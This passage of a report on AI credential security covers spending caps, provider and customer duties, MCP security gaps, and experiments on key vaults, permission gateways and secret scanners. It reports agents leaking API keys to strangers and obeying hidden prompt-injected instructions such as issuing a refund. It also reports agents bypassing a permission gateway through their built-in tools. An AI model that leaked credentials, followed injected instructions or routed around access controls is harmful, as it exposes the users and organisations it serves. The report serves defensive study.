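Those who favour strict rules point out that the researcher isn't the only one at risk, because a key on one person's server can give access to the whole organisation's account. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar risk in a scenario where a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and never reviews the decision. An attacker who takes over a minor tool then gains all of that access and can approve payments.

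The argument against strict rules is that people get round them when they slow work down. If the approved route takes a week, some researchers will use a personal account and a rented server, where the organisation has no logs, no login requirements and no way to switch anything off. A strict rule can leave the organisation less secure than a moderate one that people follow. ETSI makes some allowance for research, since its standard isn't meant for academics who build AI systems only to study them and won't deploy them.

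Both sides could probably accept an approved route that is also the quickest. An organisation could offer researchers a ready-made environment with a working login, a virtual key with a small budget and an automatic end date. Only projects that need more would then have to go through the review. Building and maintaining this environment costs money, and a small research group may not have anyone to do it.

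Spending caps have a different drawback. A hard cap stops the service once it is reached, whether the use came from a thief or from customers on a busy day. If the retailer sets its cap at twice the normal use, the assistant may stop working in the week before Christmas, when customers ask most about their parcels. An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose to shut the service down.

The damage from an interruption depends on what the key is for. A developer's test key can have a low, hard spending cap, because reaching it would only interrupt that developer's work. For the live service, the retailer could set alerts at several levels and a hard cap well above the spending it expects on its busiest day. It can work out the cap from the loss it could bear and the time it would need to respond. If it could absorb a loss of $10,000 and is confident that someone will respond within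 two days, even over a weekend, the cap can be $5,000 a day. A company that would lose more from an hour's interruption than from a theft of that size may reasonably choose a higher cap and pay for faster monitoring.

### Who should carry the duty

Providers, software makers and customers could each prevent some of these losses, and each has reasons to think that the others should do more.

Only the customer knows, for example, that a contractor left in March, that a key belongs to a cancelled project, or that heavy use at midnight isn't a planned test. Providers can't see a key in a settings file on someone's laptop. They also argue, with some justification, that a customer who never pays for the use of stolen keys has little reason to protect them.

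There is a case for putting more of the duty on providers, because they decide which controls customers can use. A customer can't set a cap or limit a key to certain addresses unless the provider offers that setting. Providers also see traffic from all their customers, so they can recognise a pattern as suspicious even when it looks normal in any one account, and a provider alerted Comet to its stolen keys. One change by a provider protects every customer, including those with no security staff. But the customer usually receives the bill, so the provider has a weaker financial reason to make the change.

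Protocol designers and the developers who build on their work have the same dispute over MCP. Its documentation states that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles, and TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* describes this as shifting the burden to implementation. Some of this flexibility is justified. A tool that runs on one person's laptop doesn't need the login system of a public website, and a protocol that required one would have attracted fewer developers. But the NSA finds that many implementations leave out authentication entirely, and that the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire.

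ETSI divides the duties by role. Developers must provide security updates where possible and tell operators about threats they can't fix, while operators must pass on the updates, apply controls and keep logs. A company that both builds and runs a system has both sets of duties. The division is reasonable, but it works best when developers and operators have a contract. ETSI acknowledges that some of the developers' duties fit open-source models less well, and many exposed servers run free software whose operators have no contract with its developers.

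The fairest arrangement gives each duty to whoever can carry it out most easily. Providers would offer caps, expiring keys and restrictions on where a key works, and would switch on a modest cap for every new account. Customers would adjust the cap, choose who gets access and remove people who leave. Software makers would set their programs to require a login before accepting connections from other machines. The login requirement matters most for hobbyists who run a model server at home, because they are unlikely to read a government guide and the default setting may be their only protection.

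## Tests of the defences

Most official advice on hardening is based on past incidents and engineering judgement. Researchers have tested a few of the controls directly, usually in small experiments and often on systems they built themselves.

### Keeping the key away from the model

An AI agent that holds an API key can reveal it, as METR's agent did when a stranger asked for it. A vault, also called a broker, keeps the key where the agent can't access it. The agent names the service to call, and a separate program adds the key and sends the request.

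Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the product's isolated environment for agents and let it use one outside service at a time, first FRED, an economic database, and then GitHub. The code searched its environment variables and 12 common storage places for keys. It also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, which would have revealed any key the vault had attached to a request for the wrong destination. The code found no keys. An authenticated call to GitHub succeeded, so a broken internet connection doesn't explain the result.

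The vault passed all 16 checks, but that total excludes a failed call to FRED, which rejected the request because the vault had put the key in the wrong part of it. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration fault and score it separately, although they seem to have counted the vault's success with GitHub among the 16.

The experiment had no comparison without a vault and no attack on a language model, so it can't show how much a vault reduces leaks. It also didn't measure delay or cover redirects, in which a permitted site sends a request on to another address. The omission of redirects is important because Comet's intruder probably obtained keys by changing where a trusted program sent them.

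*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compared agents with and without a broker. Some prompts were meant to make the agent reveal a credential, and others to make it use the credential for something outside its task.

| Outcome | Agent holds the credential | Broker holds the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key leaked | 100% of trials | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use succeeded | 0% | 0% |
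| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% |
| Median time, web request | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms |
| Median time, SSH command | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms |

The margins of error for unauthorised use imply about 100 trials per condition. The broker stopped the leaks of web API keys. SSH keys never leaked and unauthorised use never succeeded, even without the broker, so the results show no benefit in either case. The 100% leak rate is a poor guide to how often real agents leak keys, because scripts ran each scenario with fixed prompts.

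The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command. Users would not notice this delay, because a model's reply usually takes seconds. But the tests used services on a local machine, and a vault elsewhere on the network would add more delay.

A vault can also protect agents from fake websites. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that agents sent credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes without being asked to log in. Having agents verify the destination reduced the leaks and helped them finish legitimate tasks. A vault that ties each key to one address does this check in code, without relying on the model to recognise a fake site.

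### Misuse of permitted actions

A vault doesn't check whether a request is appropriate. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant issue refunds, and a customer's delivery note contains a hidden instruction to issue one. If the assistant follows the instruction, the vault adds the key and the refund goes through, even though the key never leaked.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this. On their 25-point scale, a vault lowers the risk posed by a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the risk posed by a connection with too many rights only from 20 to 15. The researchers based these scores on their own judgement, and suggest replacing some of them with measurements by running a published set of prompt injection attacks against agents that use a vault.

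*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway designed for this remaining risk. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent can't alter. Users sign every message with a secret key, so the gateway can identify who made the latest request and check each tool call against that person's rules.

Kodathala first tried eight attacks on 15 models, running each attack five times and recording a failure if the model attempted the forbidden action even once. Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, and two other models refused only three. With the gateway in place, none of the forbidden actions went through. Kodathala notes that this was expected, since the rules prohibited those actions for the person making the request. The useful finding is how much the models' own refusals varied.

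A second test used a simulated bank and two models. The attacks failed even without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower their success rate. With the gateway, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. It blocked seven tool calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. A rule that allows payments only to known recipients will keep blocking such payments unless a person can approve exceptions.

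The gateway also gave no protection when agents kept their own built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web, because the models used those tools and never went through the gateway. Storing the keys only on the gateway helps, because an agent that bypasses it then has no key to use. Permission checks and vaults therefore work better together than separately. Neither stops an injected instruction to do something the user is allowed to do, such as reading an order already open on the employee's screen.

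### One login, many callers

Permission checks depend on identifying who makes each request, but many MCP servers identify the caller only at the first login. Suppose a manager at the retailer connects an MCP server to the company's Slack account. The server stores the token so that the manager needn't log in for every request. Later, a different program connects to the same server and requests recent messages. If the server checks only that it has a valid token, it fetches them with the manager's rights. Slack accepts the request because the token is valid, so the second program gets the messages without having to steal the token.

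Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this flaw "caller identity confusion". They collected the source code of 6,137 MCP servers and wrote a program to examine it in three steps:

1. It finds the tools that each server offers and the code that runs when someone calls them.
2. It follows that code to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a permission check along the way.
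3. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, it runs the server on the researchers' own machine, calls the tool and sees whether the call succeeds without fresh authorisation.

The program flagged 2,846 servers (46.4%) and rated 2,554 as secure. The remaining 737 apparently received no result. Excluding those, it flagged 52.7%.

Huang and colleagues list 1,279 of the flagged servers under "no authorisation check", so not all of these failures involve a login that served the wrong caller. The other 1,567 flagged servers (29% of those with a verdict) had some kind of check but reused an earlier approval or applied the check inconsistently. These servers are the study's best evidence that having a login isn't enough.

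Popular projects were no safer. Of the 66 rated servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 23 were secure. The researchers checked a sample of 100 projects by hand and found that the program missed 8% to 10% of cases when detecting authorisation and raised false alarms in 4% to 5%.

The study measures flaws in published code, not in running services. Many of these servers probably run on individual users' laptops, where the flaw does little harm unless another program can reach the server. The 46.4% figure therefore can't be combined with the share of live servers that lack OAuth, which comes from internet scans.

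To repair the flaw, a server should create a separate session for each connection, tie the login and the caller's identity to that session, and check every tool call against it. A second program then has to log in for itself. Huang and colleagues include a short code example, but it identifies the caller by comparing a name the caller supplies with a stored one, so anyone who knows the name could pass the check. A real server needs proof of identity, such as a token issued to that caller or a cryptographic signature. The researchers didn't measure how well the repair works across many servers, but they and the developers of one popular project confirmed that an update had fixed that project's vulnerability.

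### Multi-factor authentication for people and programs

The strongest measurement of any control in this field is of multifactor authentication (MFA) for people's logins. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that MFA reduces the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. If 1,000 accounts with leaked passwords would otherwise have been compromised, about 14 still would be with MFA.

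Microsoft sells login systems, and the study compared existing accounts instead of assigning MFA at random. Organisations that turn on MFA may also be more careful in other ways, but the effect is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain most of it.

The result should carry over fairly well to staff who log in to an AI gateway or admin console, because they use the same kinds of passwords and second factors. It may be too optimistic for staff at leading AI companies, who attract more determined attackers than an average business does. It also doesn't cover a contractor who logs in properly and then lets friends use the account.

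The estimate doesn't apply to API keys, because a service that accepts a key doesn't require a second factor. MFA on the owner's account can stop a thief from logging in to create new keys, but a key that has already leaked keeps working.

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes similar protection for agents. A separate program would use secure hardware to store a different key for each service, so the agent couldn't copy the keys. A person would use a passkey to sign a statement of what the agent may do and for how long. Routine calls would then go through automatically, while risky ones would need approval on the person's phone. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so there are no results to compare with Microsoft's.

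### Finding keys in code

Scanners that search code for text that matches known key formats raise many false alarms. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell real keys from false alarms.

The researchers used a public collection of 97,479 possible secrets from 818 GitHub projects, of which people had labelled 15,084 as real. Each model received a candidate secret with about 200 characters of surrounding code. The best model was a version of Meta's small LLaMA 3.1 that the researchers had trained for this task. On 3,000 test samples, half of them real secrets, it raised 4 false alarms and missed 37 secrets.

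Real secrets are much rarer than that among pattern matches, which makes false alarms more common in practice. If the model made errors at the same rates across the whole collection, it would raise about 220 false alarms and miss about 370 secrets. Reporting every match would instead produce over 82,000 false alarms.

Training accounted for much of the difference between the models. The trained model scored 0.985 on a scale that accounts for both missed secrets and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, without special training, scored 0.84, rising to 0.94 when the prompt included several examples. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found similar problems with open models used as general code scanners. These models often reported a hard-coded secret where a program loaded its settings from a separate file, a common way to keep secrets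 out of the code.

Rahman and colleagues drew every sample in their test from a pattern search, so a key that matched no pattern never reached the model and didn't count as a miss. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) found that such searches can miss a key simply because of the character that follows it. Of 16 characters that often follow keys in real code, eight caused Gitleaks, a popular scanner, to reject the key.

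Scanners looked less effective in a newer test. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) compared nine scanners on 194 credentials found in one organisation's live web applications. The best scanner found 77.8% of the credentials, and 86.3% of its alarms were correct. The best scanner that only searches the text of files found 36.6%. Some credentials were encrypted in the page's code and became readable only when the code ran.

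All nine scanners missed 27 of the credentials (13.9%). The language model that Gorijala used to help compile the list also missed them, and only a manual search found them. There may be others that nobody found. Gorijala acknowledges a conflict of interest as a tool developer. The results come from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud and may not apply elsewhere.

Code scanners also miss keys that people paste into chats. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that can run on a laptop and mark passwords, keys and personal data before a company stores the text. According to the card, the model can miss unfamiliar key formats and remove harmless examples.

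### Controls that still need a test

These experiments don't measure how well spending caps, regular key replacement, short-lived credentials, misuse alerts or two-person approval protect a working AI system. All are sensible measures. Simple arithmetic shows how a cap limits losses, but not how often it interrupts legitimate work or whether anyone responds to an alert. Teleport's survey gives some support for least privilege, and internet scans support requiring a login by default, but neither source is an experiment.

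Tests of leakage during everyday programming are also scarce. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leakage under realistic conditions. An agent may print a key in temporary output that no scanner checks.

A large company could test its alerts with a drill. The security team would choose 60 projects that use a paid model and randomly give half of them a new alert, such as one that warns the project's staff when someone uses their key from an unfamiliar IP address. Over several months, the team would simulate the theft of each project's key by using it from an outside machine, starting at an unannounced time and spending $5 an hour for up to two days. It would record how long the staff took to revoke the key, then try the key again to check that it had stopped working.

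The difference between the two groups would show how much time the alert saves, which the company could weigh against the number of false alarms. The 60 drills would cost at most $14,400 in model access. Senior managers would have to agree to the drills beforehand, and the company should promise not to punish slow teams, or staff may hide their mistakes.

Spending caps need a larger trial because thefts are rare in any one company. A model provider could randomly assign new customers one of two default caps, which they could change. If one account in 1,000 suffered a theft each year, each group of 100,000 accounts would have about 100 thefts a year. The provider could then compare the two groups' losses and how often each cap cut off legitimate customers.
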